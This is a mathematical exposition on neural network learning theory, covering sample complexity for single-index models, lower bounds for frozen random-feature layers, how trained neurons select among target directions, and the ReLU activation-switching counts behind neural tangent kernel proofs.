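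But we don't know which of the 1,300 starts is the good one. We can't calculate overlaps without knowing v, so we can't keep the start with the largest overlap, as Bruna and colleagues suggest. Comparing the losses doesn't help much either. For k = 3, an overlap of 0.1 lowers the loss by about a thousandth of its value, and detecting that difference in noisy data takes about a million examples, as many as the search itself. So we would have to train from all 1,300 starts and see which one succeeds. The runs can share examples, so this uses a tenth of the data and about 130 times the computation.

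Restarts help little in higher dimensions. For d = 10,000, finding a start with overlap 0.1 takes about 10^23 draws. If the number of draws is a fixed power of d, the largest overlap among them is only of order √(log d/d), so restarts reduce the number of samples needed by at most a power of log d. For phase retrieval, Arnaboldi and colleagues show that training many neurons together in a wider network speeds up the escape by at most a constant factor.

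(To work out the number of restarts, it's best to use the exact chance. The upper and lower bounds in Bruna and colleagues' paper only show that a start at 0.1 takes between about 40 and 1.6 million draws when d = 1,000.)

A spectral start uses the data instead of luck. We form the d × d matrix

M = Σ h(yᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ,

where h is a bounded function of the label, and start the neuron at its top eigenvector. In every direction perpendicular to v, x is independent of y, so the average of M is the same in all of them. Along v it differs, by an amount proportional to the average of h(y)(⟨v, x⟩² − 1). If this is positive and there are enough examples, the top eigenvector has a constant overlap with v. Chen and Shen (2025), in *Learning single index model with gradient descent*, study this method when the number of examples is a fixed multiple of d. With a large enough multiple, the start is typically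 already in a region around v where the loss is well behaved, and gradient descent needs a constant number of steps. From a random start it typically needs about log n steps, where n is the number of examples. A spectral start changes only the starting overlap, and it skips the search altogether. The method fails if the average of h(y)(⟨v, x⟩² − 1) is zero for every choice of h.

Wei, Damian and Lee (2026), in *Improved high-dimensional estimation with Langevin dynamics and stochastic weight averaging*, get a better starting direction from a neuron whose overlap with v stays near 1/√d throughout. They add so much random noise to training that the neuron wanders over the whole sphere, with only a slight pull from the data. The wandering averages out over time but the pull doesn't, so for odd k the average of the neuron's positions u points towards v. For even k, the pulls towards v and −v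 cancel, so they use the top eigenvector of the average of uuᵀ instead.

For even k, about d^(k/2) samples are enough to recover v in this way. For odd k, that many samples give an average position with an overlap of about d^(−1/4), and online SGD can start from there. Putting s₀ = d^(−1/4) into the formula for the number of samples gives d · d^((k−2)/2) = d^(k/2), so the second stage needs no more samples than the first. For d = 1,000, the new start has an overlap of about 0.18, and it would take about 135 million random draws to find one as good.

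### Methods that speed up the escape

Damian and colleagues had reached d^(k/2) samples earlier, from an ordinary random start. They replace the loss at u by its average over the points (u + λz)/|u + λz|, where z is a random unit vector perpendicular to u. For k = 3, the loss falls with the cube of the overlap, so we need the average of (s + λ⟨z, v⟩)³. The odd powers of ⟨z, v⟩ average to zero and its square averages to about 1/d, which gives

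s³ + 3sλ²/d.

The smoothed loss has a term proportional to s, so its slope at the equator is no longer zero. Smoothing shrinks the whole gradient, but near the equator it shrinks the random part much more than the useful part. The analysis allows λ up to d^(1/4), and at that value training takes d^(k/2) samples. For d = 1,000 and k = 3, that is about 32,000 instead of a million. In experiments with k = 3, 4 and 5 and dimensions from 256 to 8,192, the number of samples grew at close to this rate.

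The exponent k/2 is the best possible for algorithms that use the labels only through averages of y times some function of x. Gradient descent on the squared error with a new example at every step is roughly of this kind. To go below d^(k/2), an algorithm must use the labels in another way.

Reusing examples does this. In *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit*, Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024) take two gradient steps on the same examples. The first step adds a multiple of y·x to the weights. At the second step, the neuron's input ⟨u, x⟩ for the same x has shifted by about ηd·y, because |x|² is close to d. The second gradient therefore contains y², y³ and higher powers of the label, which can have a lower information exponent than y. For y = z³ − 3z, the average of y²(z² − 1) is 36, so y² has exponent 2, and y³ has exponent 1.

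The generative exponent is the lowest exponent achievable by transforming the label. It is at most 2 for every polynomial, and Lee and colleagues prove that a small network can learn any polynomial σ from about d samples, up to powers of log d. The overlap still starts at 1/√d, but the number of steps the neuron takes to escape from this value grows only like a power of log d.

These gains depend on the learning rate. *From Information to Generative Exponent* analyses a related method that first updates the neuron's output weight with a learning rate η and then updates u on the same example, which brings y² into the second update. For z³ − 3z, it needs about d² or d/η² samples, whichever is smaller, ignoring logarithmic factors. When η is below 1/√d, or about 0.03 for d = 1,000, the y² term is too weak to matter. At the same d, the method needs about 100,000 samples with η = 0.1 and about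 1,000 with η = 1. The larger learning rate speeds up the neuron's escape from the same starting point.

Reuse can also remove the logarithm for k = 2. Kovačević, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD*, use all the examples at every step. For σ(z) = z² and a loss that rewards only the correlation between the neuron's output and the label, training still fails with fewer than about d log d samples. This is because the largest of n labels is about 2 log n, and a single example with such a label can pull the neuron towards its own x more strongly than all the others together pull it towards v. Truncating σ bounds the labels, and about d samples are then enough, though one-pass SGD still needs about d log d. The paper also shows that, with the squared error and small initial weights, gradient descent on about d samples finds v in about log d steps.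 One-pass SGD takes about d log d steps, each on one new example.

Barzilai and Shamir (2026) prove in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* that ordinary SGD also needs about d^(k−1) samples for k ≥ 2, up to logarithms. The earlier lower bound was for SGD that rescales the weights at every step and uses very small step sizes. Their theorem covers SGD without rescaling, with step sizes up to about 1/√d. It applies to two-layer networks with bounded targets, the correlation loss and one new example per step, so it doesn't contradict the results on reuse, where the network sees each example more than once.

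The proof uses the geometry of random directions. While the average gradient is negligible, the weights are their starting values plus a sum of random multiples of the examples. After n steps, their component along v has grown to about η√n and their length to about η√(nd). The ratio is 1/√d, so the direction of the weights keeps changing, but its overlap with v stays about as small as at the start.

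Barzilai and Shamir also give a target that is far harder to learn than its information exponent suggests. The function sin(√d·⟨v, x⟩) has k = 1, but its first Hermite coefficient is √d·exp(−d/2), or about 10^(−216) for d = 1,000. They prove that networks of this kind make almost no progress on it for at least exp(d^(1/3)) steps. The counts based on k assume that the first non-zero coefficient doesn't shrink as d grows.

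## How wide a layer must be: frozen neurons and trained neurons

When a neuron's weights are trained, it turns towards its target direction v, though it may do so very slowly. If only the output weights are trained, the neurons keep their random starting weights and never get closer to v. The two cases require enormously different layer widths, and neither width is simply the number of random draws needed to get one neuron that is already aligned with v.

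Researchers call a neuron a random feature if its input weights stay at their random starting values. A layer of m random features computes Σ aᵢσ(⟨wᵢ, x⟩), and training chooses only the output weights aᵢ, so it is ordinary linear regression on m fixed functions. Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, point out that many proofs that gradient descent succeeds on very wide networks rely on showing that the first-layer weights barely move. The trained network then behaves like a layer of random features, so those proofs can't explain how networks learn anything that random features can't.

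### Spanning without aligning

With probability 99%, all 10,000 neurons of a random layer in 1,000 dimensions are more than 80° away from both v and −v, so none of them responds to v in particular. E, Ma and Wu (2019), in *A Comparative Analysis of Optimization and Generalization Properties of Two-layer Neural Network*, offer this as the intuition for why frozen neurons do badly on a target that is itself a single neuron. But the lack of alignment doesn't by itself show that a frozen layer can't represent a function that depends only on ⟨v, x⟩.

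The argument fails as a proof even for linear neurons (σ(z) = z). A layer of linear neurons computes ⟨Σ aᵢwᵢ, x⟩, so it represents ⟨v, x⟩ exactly whenever v = Σ aᵢwᵢ. With probability 1, d random directions are linearly independent, so when m = d this equation has a solution for every v.

Under orthogonal initialisation, u₁ to u_d are perpendicular unit vectors, and the solution is aᵢ = ⟨uᵢ, v⟩. Neuron i contributes the vector ⟨uᵢ, v⟩uᵢ, whose component along v is ⟨uᵢ, v⟩², or about 1/d. The d contributions add up to 1 along v and cancel in every direction perpendicular to it. For d = 1,000, the neurons together reproduce v exactly, even though there is a 99% probability that all of them are more than 81° from v.

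Independent neurons also span the space, but the output weights may have to be large. Suppose the input weights are Gaussian with variance 1/d. With exactly d neurons, the length of the vector of output weights has the distribution of √d/|g|, where g is a standard Gaussian variable. For d = 1,000, the median length is 47. With 2,000 neurons, the shortest solution has length about 1, so a typical output weight is about 0.02.

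ReLU neurons can do the same, because z = σ(z) − σ(−z) when σ is the ReLU. If the layer has neurons with weights w and −w for each of d linearly independent vectors w, these 2d neurons can represent every linear function exactly.

### Lower bounds for frozen neurons

The dimension of the space that a frozen linear layer spans limits what the layer can fit. Yehudai and Shamir consider standard Gaussian inputs x and the target ⟨v, x⟩ with |v| = 1, for which always predicting zero has a squared error of 1. They prove that if the layer has m ≤ d/2 neurons with independent, rotationally symmetric weights, then with probability at least 1 − exp(−cd), where c is a positive constant, the squared error is at least 1/4 for every choice of output weights.

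For Gaussian inputs the squared error is |Σ aᵢwᵢ − v|², and its smallest value is the squared distance from v to the subspace spanned by the wᵢ. This subspace is random and has dimension m, so the squared length of v's projection onto it follows a Beta(m/2, (d−m)/2) distribution, which has mean m/d. The smallest error therefore averages 1 − m/d. At m = d/2 this average is ½, and for d = 1,000 the chance that the smallest error falls below ¼ is about 2 × 10^−33.

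So a layer of frozen linear neurons needs a width proportional to d, while a single trained neuron is enough. This difference is significant but far smaller than exponential.

For a ReLU target, Yehudai and Shamir prove a much stronger bound. The target is a single ReLU neuron with a constant added inside, max(0, ⟨w*, x⟩ + b), and the length of w* is d³. For a suitable b, and for every direction of w*, a frozen layer that gets the squared error down to 1/50 must satisfy

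m · max|aᵢ| ≥ exp(cd)/(200d⁴),

except with a probability exponentially small in d. Either the number of neurons or the largest output weight has to be exponential. (The printed proof mixes up the error with its square in one step. What it supports is a squared error of 1/2,500, which changes only the constant.)

The proof does not use the bound on spherical caps. It goes roughly as follows.

1. Adding up about 6d² ReLUs with evenly spaced constants and alternating signs produces a triangular wave ψ, which goes up and down between −1 and 1 with period 4.
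2. Take a weight vector w of length d and consider the function ψ(⟨w, x⟩). Waves in slightly different directions are almost uncorrelated. For d = 1,000, two weight vectors only 1° apart give values of ⟨w, x⟩ that typically differ by about 17, which is more than four periods.
3. A fixed function can't be strongly correlated with many functions that are uncorrelated with one another. Its squared correlation with a wave in a random direction is therefore at most 20·exp(−cd) times its own mean square, on average.
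4. If a frozen layer has m neurons and no output weight larger than A, its correlation with the wave is at most about mA·exp(−cd). The wave's own mean square is at least 1/6, so the layer can't come close to it unless mA is exponential.
5. The wave is a sum of ReLU neurons that share the direction w. If the layer could approximate every one of them closely, it could approximate the sum as well. It must therefore fail for at least one value of b.
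6. Multiplying the target by d² turns a very small error into one of constant size and raises the length of the weights from d to d³. The frozen weights are rotationally symmetric, so the result holds for every direction.

The theorem also covers features computed by a deep network whose first layer is random, because it allows any functions of Wx, where W is a random matrix whose rows point in uniformly random directions. A second theorem allows features from any fixed distribution, including those that describe a ReLU network whose weights barely change during training. However, it only guarantees that some target direction is hard, whereas the first theorem covers all of them.

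Yehudai and Shamir stress that gradient descent on a single ReLU neuron easily learns a target ReLU neuron. Their bounds apply only to layers whose weights stay at their starting values.

### How much depends on the size of the target's weights

The target's weight vector has length d³, which is a billion when d = 1,000. Multiplying the target by a positive constant multiplies the best approximation by the same constant, so we can restate the theorem for a target with weights of length 1. The squared error it rules out is then 1/(50d⁶). For d = 1,000 this is 2 × 10^−20, a typical deviation of about 10^−10, whereas predicting zero for max(0, ⟨v, x⟩) gives a squared error of ½. The theorem therefore shows that frozen layers can't approximate an ordinary neuron to about ten decimal places, but it doesn't show how well they do at more usual accuracies.

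The Hermite expansion gives a rough estimate of how wide the layer must be. The mean square of max(0, ⟨v, x⟩) is 0.5, of which the constant contributes 0.159, the linear term 0.25, the quadratic term 0.080 and all higher terms together 0.011. The quadratic term corresponds to the matrix vvᵀ, which belongs to a space of d(d+1)/2 dimensions. Averaged over the direction of v, any m fixed features capture at most a fraction 1/d + 2m/d² of this term. With d = 1,000 and 250,000 frozen neurons, about half of it remains, so the average squared error is at least about 0.04.

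Capturing most of the degree-4 term, which contributes 0.007, takes on the order of d⁴/24 features, or 40 billion. Each further gain in accuracy requires a number of features that grows as a higher power of d. For a neuron with weights of length 1 and a fixed accuracy, this counting gives a lower bound on the number of features that is a power of d. The bound becomes exponential only when very high degrees matter.

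Yehudai and Shamir also prove that, for smooth σ and bounded inputs, a wide enough network learns any polynomial of fixed degree with bounded coefficients. The width in the theorem is a power of d, but the power is so large that for degree 2 and d = 1,000 the width is above 10^195. This result is consistent with the lower bound because no low-degree polynomial is close to a ReLU neuron with very large weights.

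Yehudai and Shamir conjectured that the condition on the output weights was unnecessary. Kamath, Montasser and Srebro (2020), in *Approximate is Good Enough*, proved this. They show that if m random features are to approximate every ReLU neuron in a certain class with an expected error ε < ¼, then m must be at least exponential in d, whatever the output weights are. (They define the error as half the squared difference.)

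Suppose t functions, each with mean square 1, are almost uncorrelated with one another. The m features span a space of at most m dimensions, and the parts of the t functions that lie in this space have squared lengths adding up to at most about m. So unless m is at least a constant fraction of t, most of the functions lie mostly outside the space, and this holds for any choice of output weights. For the triangular waves, t is exponential in d.

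The improvement removes one of the theorem's two conditions, but the class still contains neurons with weight vectors of length up to order d³ and constants up to order d⁴. The theorem also concerns the worst neuron in the class. If the features are rotationally symmetric, however, the expected error is the same for every direction of the target's weight vector, so the worst case depends only on the vector's length and the constant.

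Comparable bounds are much harder to prove for classification, where only the sign of the output counts. Kamath and colleagues prove that approximating the d functions that each return the sign of one coordinate requires a number of features proportional to d. They also show that proving a bound that grows faster than any power of d, for an explicit class of functions, would imply new lower bounds for a simple kind of logical circuit. Proving such circuit bounds was a long-standing open problem in 2020.

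### An experiment in ten dimensions

E and colleagues compared frozen and trained neurons. The target was a single ReLU neuron, max(0, x₁), on inputs from the unit sphere in 10 dimensions. They used 50 training examples, started the output weights at zero, and measured the test error on 10,000 new examples.

| Width | Frozen neurons | Trained neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | gradient descent did not converge | converged and predicted well on new examples |
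| 50 | converged, more slowly | slightly better on new examples, but worse than at width 4 |
| 1,000 | almost the same as trained | almost the same as frozen |

The experiment clearly shows that moving the neurons helps when there are few of them. It is a weak test of near-perpendicularity, because it uses only ten dimensions. The typical overlap between a random neuron and the target is then 0.32, and about 59 of 1,000 random neurons start within 60° of the target. The closest is usually about 33° away. The frozen layer of width 1,000 therefore had plenty of roughly aligned neurons.

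Counting dimensions explains the results better. Four frozen neurons span only four of the ten dimensions. At width 50, the frozen layer has as many neurons as there are training examples, so the network can fit them whether or not it has learned the target.

The near-identical results at width 1,000 are the effect that Yehudai and Shamir describe, where a wide network's first layer hardly moves. E and colleagues prove that a wide enough network with small starting output weights stays close to its frozen counterpart throughout training. The width in their theorem grows at least as fast as the sixth power of the number of examples, which for 50 examples is about 16 billion, so the effect appeared at a far smaller width than the theorem guarantees. E and colleagues also trained networks of various widths until the training error was below 0.00001, and found that the narrow ones did well on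 new examples but the very wide ones did not.

E and colleagues also prove a lower bound for frozen networks trained on n examples. For some function in a large class, the error is at least of order 1/(d(n+1)^(1/d)). Halving this bound takes about 2^d times as many examples. The proof uses a classical result of Andrew Barron, that no set of n fixed functions can approximate every function in the class well. It doesn't use overlaps or caps. The bound concerns the worst function in the class, so it doesn't show that a single neuron is that hard to learn.

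### A width that comes from a cap

A cap does determine the required width in a theorem by Safran and Shamir (2015), from *On the Quality of the Initial Basin in Overspecified Neural Networks*. They study how likely a random start is to lie in a favourable region of weight space. For a two-layer ReLU network and a fixed set of training examples, they divide weight space into regions called basins. Within a basin, a fixed set of examples activates each neuron, and each output weight has a fixed sign. Every local minimum inside a basin has the lowest loss in that basin, so this loss measures how good the start is.

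Extra neurons can't make a basin worse, because we can set their weights to zero without leaving the basin. So it is enough for some subset of the neurons to start well.

Suppose that a network with n neurons fits the data exactly, that the weight vector of each neuron times its output weight has length at most B, and that all inputs have length at most 1. Let D be the dimension of the space that the inputs span. Safran and Shamir show that a width of c·n/p, for any c ≥ 2, gives a basin whose lowest loss is at most ε, with probability at least 1 − exp(−cn/4). Here

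p = (r√(1 − r²/4))^(D−1) / (2π(D−1)), with r = √ε/(nB).

The expression in the brackets is the sine of the angular radius of a cap with straight-line radius r, so p is a lower bound on such a cap's share of the sphere in D dimensions. The width is large enough for several random neurons to fall into a small cap around each of the n correct neurons.

For n = 1, B = 1, ε = 0.01 and a probability of 99%, the formula gives about 23,000 neurons when D = 3 and over a trillion when D = 10. The input dimension d does not matter if the data lie in a low-dimensional subspace.

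Another theorem in the same paper shows that a network can start in a good basin without alignment. If the N training inputs are linearly independent, which requires N ≤ d, a random start lies in a basin containing a global minimum with probability at least 1 − N(3/4)^m. It is enough that each example switches on at least one of the m neurons whose output weight has the right sign. A random neuron meets both conditions for a given example with probability ¼.

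For 1,000 examples in 1,000 dimensions, 41 neurons are enough for a 99% chance. Getting a neuron within 60° of a given direction would take about 10^64 neurons. Both theorems are purely geometric, and Safran and Shamir don't claim that gradient descent finds the minimum. Fitting at most d examples exactly also doesn't guarantee that the network will do well on new ones.

### Trained neurons choose the closest target

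When the first layer trains, a neuron that starts at an overlap of 1/√d can still reach its target, and the escape times in the previous section measure how long that takes. Extra width matters when there are several targets, because each needs at least one neuron.

Suppose the function to be learned is a sum of P terms, σ(⟨v₁, x⟩) + … + σ(⟨v_P, x⟩), with perpendicular directions v₁ to v_P and information exponent k. Let sᵢ be a neuron's overlap with vᵢ. If neurons don't affect one another, the average gradient changes sᵢ at a rate proportional to

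sᵢ^(k−1) − sᵢ · (s₁^k + … + s_P^k),

where the second term comes from keeping the neuron's length at 1. Dividing by sᵢ and comparing two targets i and j removes this second term, and the logarithm of sᵢ/sⱼ changes at the rate sᵢ^(k−2) − sⱼ^(k−2).

For k ≥ 3, the larger overlap grows faster. If k = 3 and a neuron starts with overlaps of 0.06 and 0.05 with two targets, the second overlap is only about 0.17 when the first reaches 0.5. With k = 4, it is about 0.08. The neuron ends up at the target it overlapped with most at the start.

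For k = 2 the rate is zero, so the ratio never changes. The neuron moves into the subspace spanned by the targets but doesn't converge to any one of them.

We can now count the neurons. By symmetry, each of the P targets is equally likely to be a given neuron's closest, so a neuron chooses a particular target with probability 1/P. The chance that m independent neurons all miss that target is (1 − 1/P)^m ≤ exp(−m/P). By the union bound, every target gets at least one neuron with probability 1 − δ if

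m ≥ P ln(P/δ).

For P = 100 and δ = 0.01, that is about 920 neurons. The dimension d doesn't appear because only the order of the overlaps matters, not their size. In 1,000 dimensions, no neuron in a layer of this width starts near any target, but the layer can still learn all 100 targets.

### Why some theorems need more neurons

This count assumes that any lead, however small, is enough. In real training, gradient noise can reverse a small lead, so proofs require the largest overlap to exceed the second largest by some margin.

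A neuron's overlaps with the P targets are approximately Gaussian, so the largest is about √(2 ln P) standard deviations. The chance that the largest squared overlap is at least 1 + c times the second largest is about P^(−c), up to logarithmic factors. A layer therefore needs about P^(1+c) neurons for every target to have a neuron with such a lead. For P = 100, the largest squared overlap is at least 1.1 times the second largest in roughly 70% of neurons, and about 1,300 neurons are enough. It is at least twice the second largest in only about 5% of neurons, which raises the required width to about 18,000.

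Ren and Lee (2025), in *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models*, obtain the smaller width, P up to logarithmic factors, for targets with a quadratic term as well as terms of degree L ≥ 3 and higher. Their theorem requires only this width, but their informal outline requires a constant-factor lead and a width that is some unspecified power of P. By the estimate above, a width of about P corresponds to a lead of order 1/ln P.

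The quadratic term also makes training faster. It pulls each neuron into the subspace spanned by the targets, where a typical overlap is 1/√P instead of 1/√d, and leaves the ratios between the overlaps almost unchanged. The higher terms then align the neuron with one target, starting from these larger overlaps. Training needs about dP^(L−1) samples, compared with Pd^(L−1) without the quadratic term. For d = 1,000, P = 100 and L = 4, that is a billion samples instead of 100 billion, ignoring logarithms and constants.

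Targets of unequal strength need more neurons. Oko, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Learning sum of diverse features*, allow each target its own polynomial, all with the same information exponent k ≥ 3. If the leading coefficient of target i is αᵢ, its overlap grows at a rate proportional to αᵢsᵢ^(k−1), and the winner is the target with the largest αᵢsᵢ^(k−2). Let ρ be the ratio between the largest and smallest coefficients. For the weakest target to win against the strongest, its squared overlap must be larger by a factor of

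C = ρ^(2/(k−2)).

The chance that a given target has such a lead in a neuron is about P^(−C), so a layer needs about P^C neurons for each target to have the lead in at least one. For ρ = 2, C is 4 when k = 3, 2 when k = 4, and about 1.2 when k = 10. A high power of the overlap amplifies a lead so much that differences in strength hardly matter.

The width in the theorem is P^(C+½)/ε up to logarithmic factors, where ε is the final error. The extra factor √P/ε is the number of neurons that must reach each target. The targets' polynomials aren't known in advance, so the network approximates each one by combining several neurons that share a direction but have different constants. The theorem also requires P to be smaller than about √d and the targets to be nearly perpendicular.

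Oko and colleagues tested the choice of targets with d = 64 and P = 16, using z³ − 3z, up to scaling, for every target. They trained 8,192 ReLU neurons for a million steps, using a new example at each step. Some neurons aligned almost exactly with one of the target directions. In a comparison network scaled so that its first layer barely moved, no neurons aligned.

The 2025 analysis of sparse autoencoders, which we discussed when extending the bounds to a whole layer, needs about P³ neurons for P features. The basic count contributes one factor of P. Searching for each feature's neuron only within its own group adds a second, and bounding all of the roughly P² competing overlaps at once adds a third.

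| Analysis | Targets | Width, ignoring logarithms and ε | At P = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry count, no margin | equal strength | P | 100 |
| Ren and Lee | equal strength, with a quadratic term | P | 100 |
| Oko and colleagues | equal strength | P^1.5 | 1,000 |
| Oko and colleagues | strengths within a factor of 2, k = 3 | P^4.5 | 1 billion |
| Sparse autoencoders (2025) | one neuron per feature | P³ | 1 million |

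These widths all suffice for a proof, but none of the papers shows that its power of P is necessary. The question does not arise in two 2026 papers on learning an XOR pattern, discussed earlier, because the number of target directions stays fixed.

The proofs of Ren and Lee and of Oko and colleagues also rely on a simplified loss, which falls as the correlation between the network's output and the label rises. With this loss, each neuron settles on a target independently of the others. With the ordinary squared error, once one neuron has learned a target, the remaining error for that target shrinks, which weakens the pull on other neurons toward it. The symmetry count doesn't cover this interaction.

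### Judging a bound on the starting overlaps

Ren and Lee's paper, which first appeared in 2024, needs every neuron's starting overlaps with the targets to be at most about 1/√d, up to logarithms. The targets can serve as coordinate axes, so these overlaps are coordinates of the weight vector. A lemma bounds the initial coordinates by

4√(2 log(4m/δ))/√d

with probability at least 1 − δ. The direct route, the plain exponential bound combined with a union bound over 2md caps, gives

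√(2 ln(2md/δ)/d).

For d = 1,000, m = 100 and δ = 0.01, the lemma gives a bound of 0.582 (4m/δ is 40,000, and its logarithm is 10.6). The direct version gives 0.183 (2md/δ is 20 million, and its logarithm is 16.8). The exact probability would give 0.167.

The lemma's bound is therefore true here but more than three times too large. Under the lemma, a neuron could be 54° from a target, while the direct bound shows that every neuron is at least 79° from every axis. The chance that any of the 100,000 coordinates exceeds 0.582 is about 10^−86, but the lemma only bounds it by 0.01. The lemma is this loose because of its leading factor of 4, which multiplies the exponent in the probability by 16.

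The logarithm in the lemma doesn't contain d, but a bound on all d coordinates must include ln d, because the largest of them grows with d relative to 1/√d. If m and δ stay fixed while d grows, the lemma's formula eventually drops below the direct one, and soon afterwards it fails as a bound on the full set of coordinates. At m = 100 and δ = 0.01, the factor 4 keeps the lemma's formula above the direct one until d ≈ 10^69.

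However, the proof needs only the P coordinates along the targets, and for those the direct bound is √(2 ln(2mP/δ)/d). When m is at least P, ln(mP) is at most 2 ln m, so the factor 4 is more than enough and the lemma holds on these coordinates for every d. The theorem is stated up to constants and logarithms, so replacing 0.582 with 0.183 would not change its statement.

Neither version helps explain which target a neuron comes to favour. An upper bound on all overlaps still allows the two largest to be tied, in which case neither of those targets is favoured. A proof also needs a lower bound on the probability that one overlap has a lead over the others, such as the estimate P^(−c) above.

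## Neurons almost perpendicular to an input, and which of them switch on or off

A ReLU neuron switches on or off exactly where its weight vector is perpendicular to the input. In 1,000 dimensions, a typical random weight vector starts within 2° of that boundary, but a small training step can switch only the neurons that start extremely close to it. To bound how many switch, we need an upper bound on the chance of a tiny overlap between weight vector and input. The cap bounds don't provide this, because they limit the chance of a large overlap.

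### The small-ball bound

The density of the overlap T, which we found by slicing the sphere, has its peak at zero for every d ≥ 3. The interval from −s to s has width 2s, so the chance of landing in it is at most 2s times the peak. The peak is Γ(d/2)/(√π Γ((d−1)/2)). Because the logarithm of Γ is convex, the ratio of the two gamma functions is at most √((d−1)/2), which gives

P(|T| ≤ s) ≤ s√(2(d−1)/π).

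For d = 1,000 and s = 0.001, the bound is 0.0252, which matches the exact chance to three digits. So only about 2.5% of neurons are within 0.06° of perpendicular to a given input. The bound is much less accurate at the typical overlap, s = 1/√d, where it gives 0.80 and the exact chance is 0.68.

Proofs about training usually work with the inner product itself. If w has independent standard Gaussian weights and x has length 1, then ⟨w, x⟩ is a standard Gaussian number in any dimension. Its density is at most 1/√(2π), so

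P(|⟨w, x⟩| ≤ R) ≤ 2R/√(2π) = R√(2/π) ≈ 0.8R.

The dimension disappears because |w| is about √d, so an inner product of R corresponds to an overlap of about R/√d.

In a layer of 10,000 neurons, the smallest |⟨w, x⟩| is about 0.0001 on average, and with 1,000 inputs the smallest of all the inner products is about a thousand times smaller. Some neurons will therefore switch on or off almost as soon as training starts. A union bound can't rule out these near-perpendicular neurons, so the proofs count them.

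### How many neurons can switch

Suppose training moves a neuron's weights from w to w′, with |w′ − w| ≤ R. For an input of length 1, ⟨w′, x⟩ differs from ⟨w, x⟩ by at most R. The neuron can therefore change state on x only if |⟨w, x⟩| ≤ R at the start, which has a probability of at most R√(2/π). On average, at most

mR√(2/π)

neurons out of m can switch on a given input. For m = 10,000 and R = 0.01, that is 80 neurons, or 0.8% of the layer.

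This count depends only on the starting weights, so the 80 still holds even if the movement depends on the data, the labels and every other neuron. This is useful because the weights are no longer random in any simple way once training begins. Since the neurons are independent at the start, the actual number in the band is also predictable. For 1,000 inputs, there is a 99% chance that no input has more than 130 neurons with |⟨w, x⟩| ≤ 0.01.

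The figure of 80 allows for the case where every neuron's weights move straight towards its boundary. If the weights moved the same distance in random directions, only about one neuron in the layer would switch, as the next rule shows.

### Two inputs at an angle

If two inputs x and x′ are at an angle φ, a random neuron is on for one and off for the other with probability φ/π.

The projection of w onto the plane containing x and x′ has a uniformly random direction, and the rest of w doesn't affect either inner product. In this plane, the lines perpendicular to x and x′ cross at φ, the angle between the inputs, and cut the plane into four wedges. The neuron is on for one input and off for the other when the projection falls in one of the two opposite wedges of angle φ. Together these wedges cover 2φ of the full 2π, so this happens with probability φ/π.

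Half of the neurons are therefore on for one of two perpendicular inputs and off for the other. For two inputs 1° apart, this is true of one neuron in 180. The same rule applies when the input is fixed and the weight vector turns. A weight vector of length √1000 that moves by 0.01 in a random direction turns by about 0.0003 radians, so the neuron switches on or off for a given input with probability 0.0001.

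Plan and Vershynin (2011), in *Dimension reduction by random hyperplane tessellations*, study how closely a finite layer follows the rule for all pairs of inputs at once. For n inputs, the number of neurons needed for a given accuracy grows like log n. With 1,000 inputs, Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound show that about 23,000 neurons are enough, with 99% probability, for the fraction of neurons that are on for one input and off for the other to be within 0.02 of φ/π for every pair. They also cover infinite sets of inputs. For the whole sphere, a number of neurons proportional to d is enough, but the constant grows quickly as the allowed error shrinks.

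The same geometry helps measure how sensitive random networks are to their inputs, because the slope of a ReLU network changes only where a neuron switches. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, bound how much the slope can differ between nearby inputs. They show that in very wide networks with L hidden layers and no bias terms, the steepest slope is of order √(d ln(eL)). An earlier bound for deep networks grew exponentially with L.

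We also need the chance that a neuron is on for both inputs. Since w and −w are equally likely, "on for both" and "off for both" have the same probability, and each is

(π − φ)/(2π).

### Why a very wide network is almost linear in its weights

Du, Zhai and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, combine these counts into a proof that training succeeds. Their network is

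f(x) = (1/√m) Σ aᵢσ(⟨wᵢ, x⟩),

with standard Gaussian starting weights and output weights aᵢ fixed at +1 or −1 at random. Gradient descent trains the wᵢ on n inputs of length 1 to minimise the squared error.

As long as no neuron switches on x, f(x) is a fixed linear function of the weights. If a neuron switches, its inner product with x has crossed zero and ends up at most R from it, so ignoring the switch causes an error of at most R/√m in that neuron's contribution. With m = 10,000 and R = 0.01, the 80 switching neurons cause a total error of at most 80 × 0.01/100 = 0.008 on average. The movement of the other neurons can change the output by up to about 0.5, so the network is linear in its weights to within a couple of per cent.

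For a network that is linear in its weights, we can solve the training exactly. Let u be the list of the n predictions and y the list of labels. Under gradient flow,

du/dt = H(y − u),

where the entry of the n × n matrix H for inputs xᵢ and xⱼ is ⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩ times the share of neurons that are on for both. This matrix is the neural tangent kernel of the network. In the limit of infinite width its entries are ⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩(π − φ)/(2π), and we write λ₀ for its smallest eigenvalue. Du and colleagues show that λ₀ is positive whenever no two inputs are parallel. If H keeps all its eigenvalues above λ₀/2, the squared error falls at least as fast as exp(−λ₀t).

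The proof must show that H hardly changes during training. Leaving out constants and the failure probability δ, it runs as follows.

1. At the start, H is close to its infinite-width limit, because each entry is an average over m independent neurons.
2. If no weight vector moves by more than R, each entry of H changes by at most about 1.6R on average, because a neuron matters only if it switches on one of the two inputs. Adding up all n² entries gives a change of order n²R, which is harmless if R is below about λ₀/n².
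3. Each neuron's gradient carries a factor 1/√m, and the error decays exponentially. The total movement of a weight vector is therefore at most of order n/(λ₀√m).
4. The movement in step 3 is below the limit in step 2 once m is of order n⁶/λ₀⁴.

Steps 2 and 3 each rely on the other. Du and colleagues avoid a circular argument by considering the first moment at which any weight vector has moved a distance R. Until then H is under control, so step 3 keeps every movement below R, which means that no weight vector ever reaches that distance.

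With δ included, the required width is of order n⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³). For 1,000 inputs, n⁶ alone is 10¹⁸. The factor λ₀⁻⁴ can be just as large, because λ₀ is never above ½ and shrinks as two inputs get closer together. Two inputs 1° apart force λ₀ below 0.0029, which makes λ₀⁻⁴ at least 15 billion.

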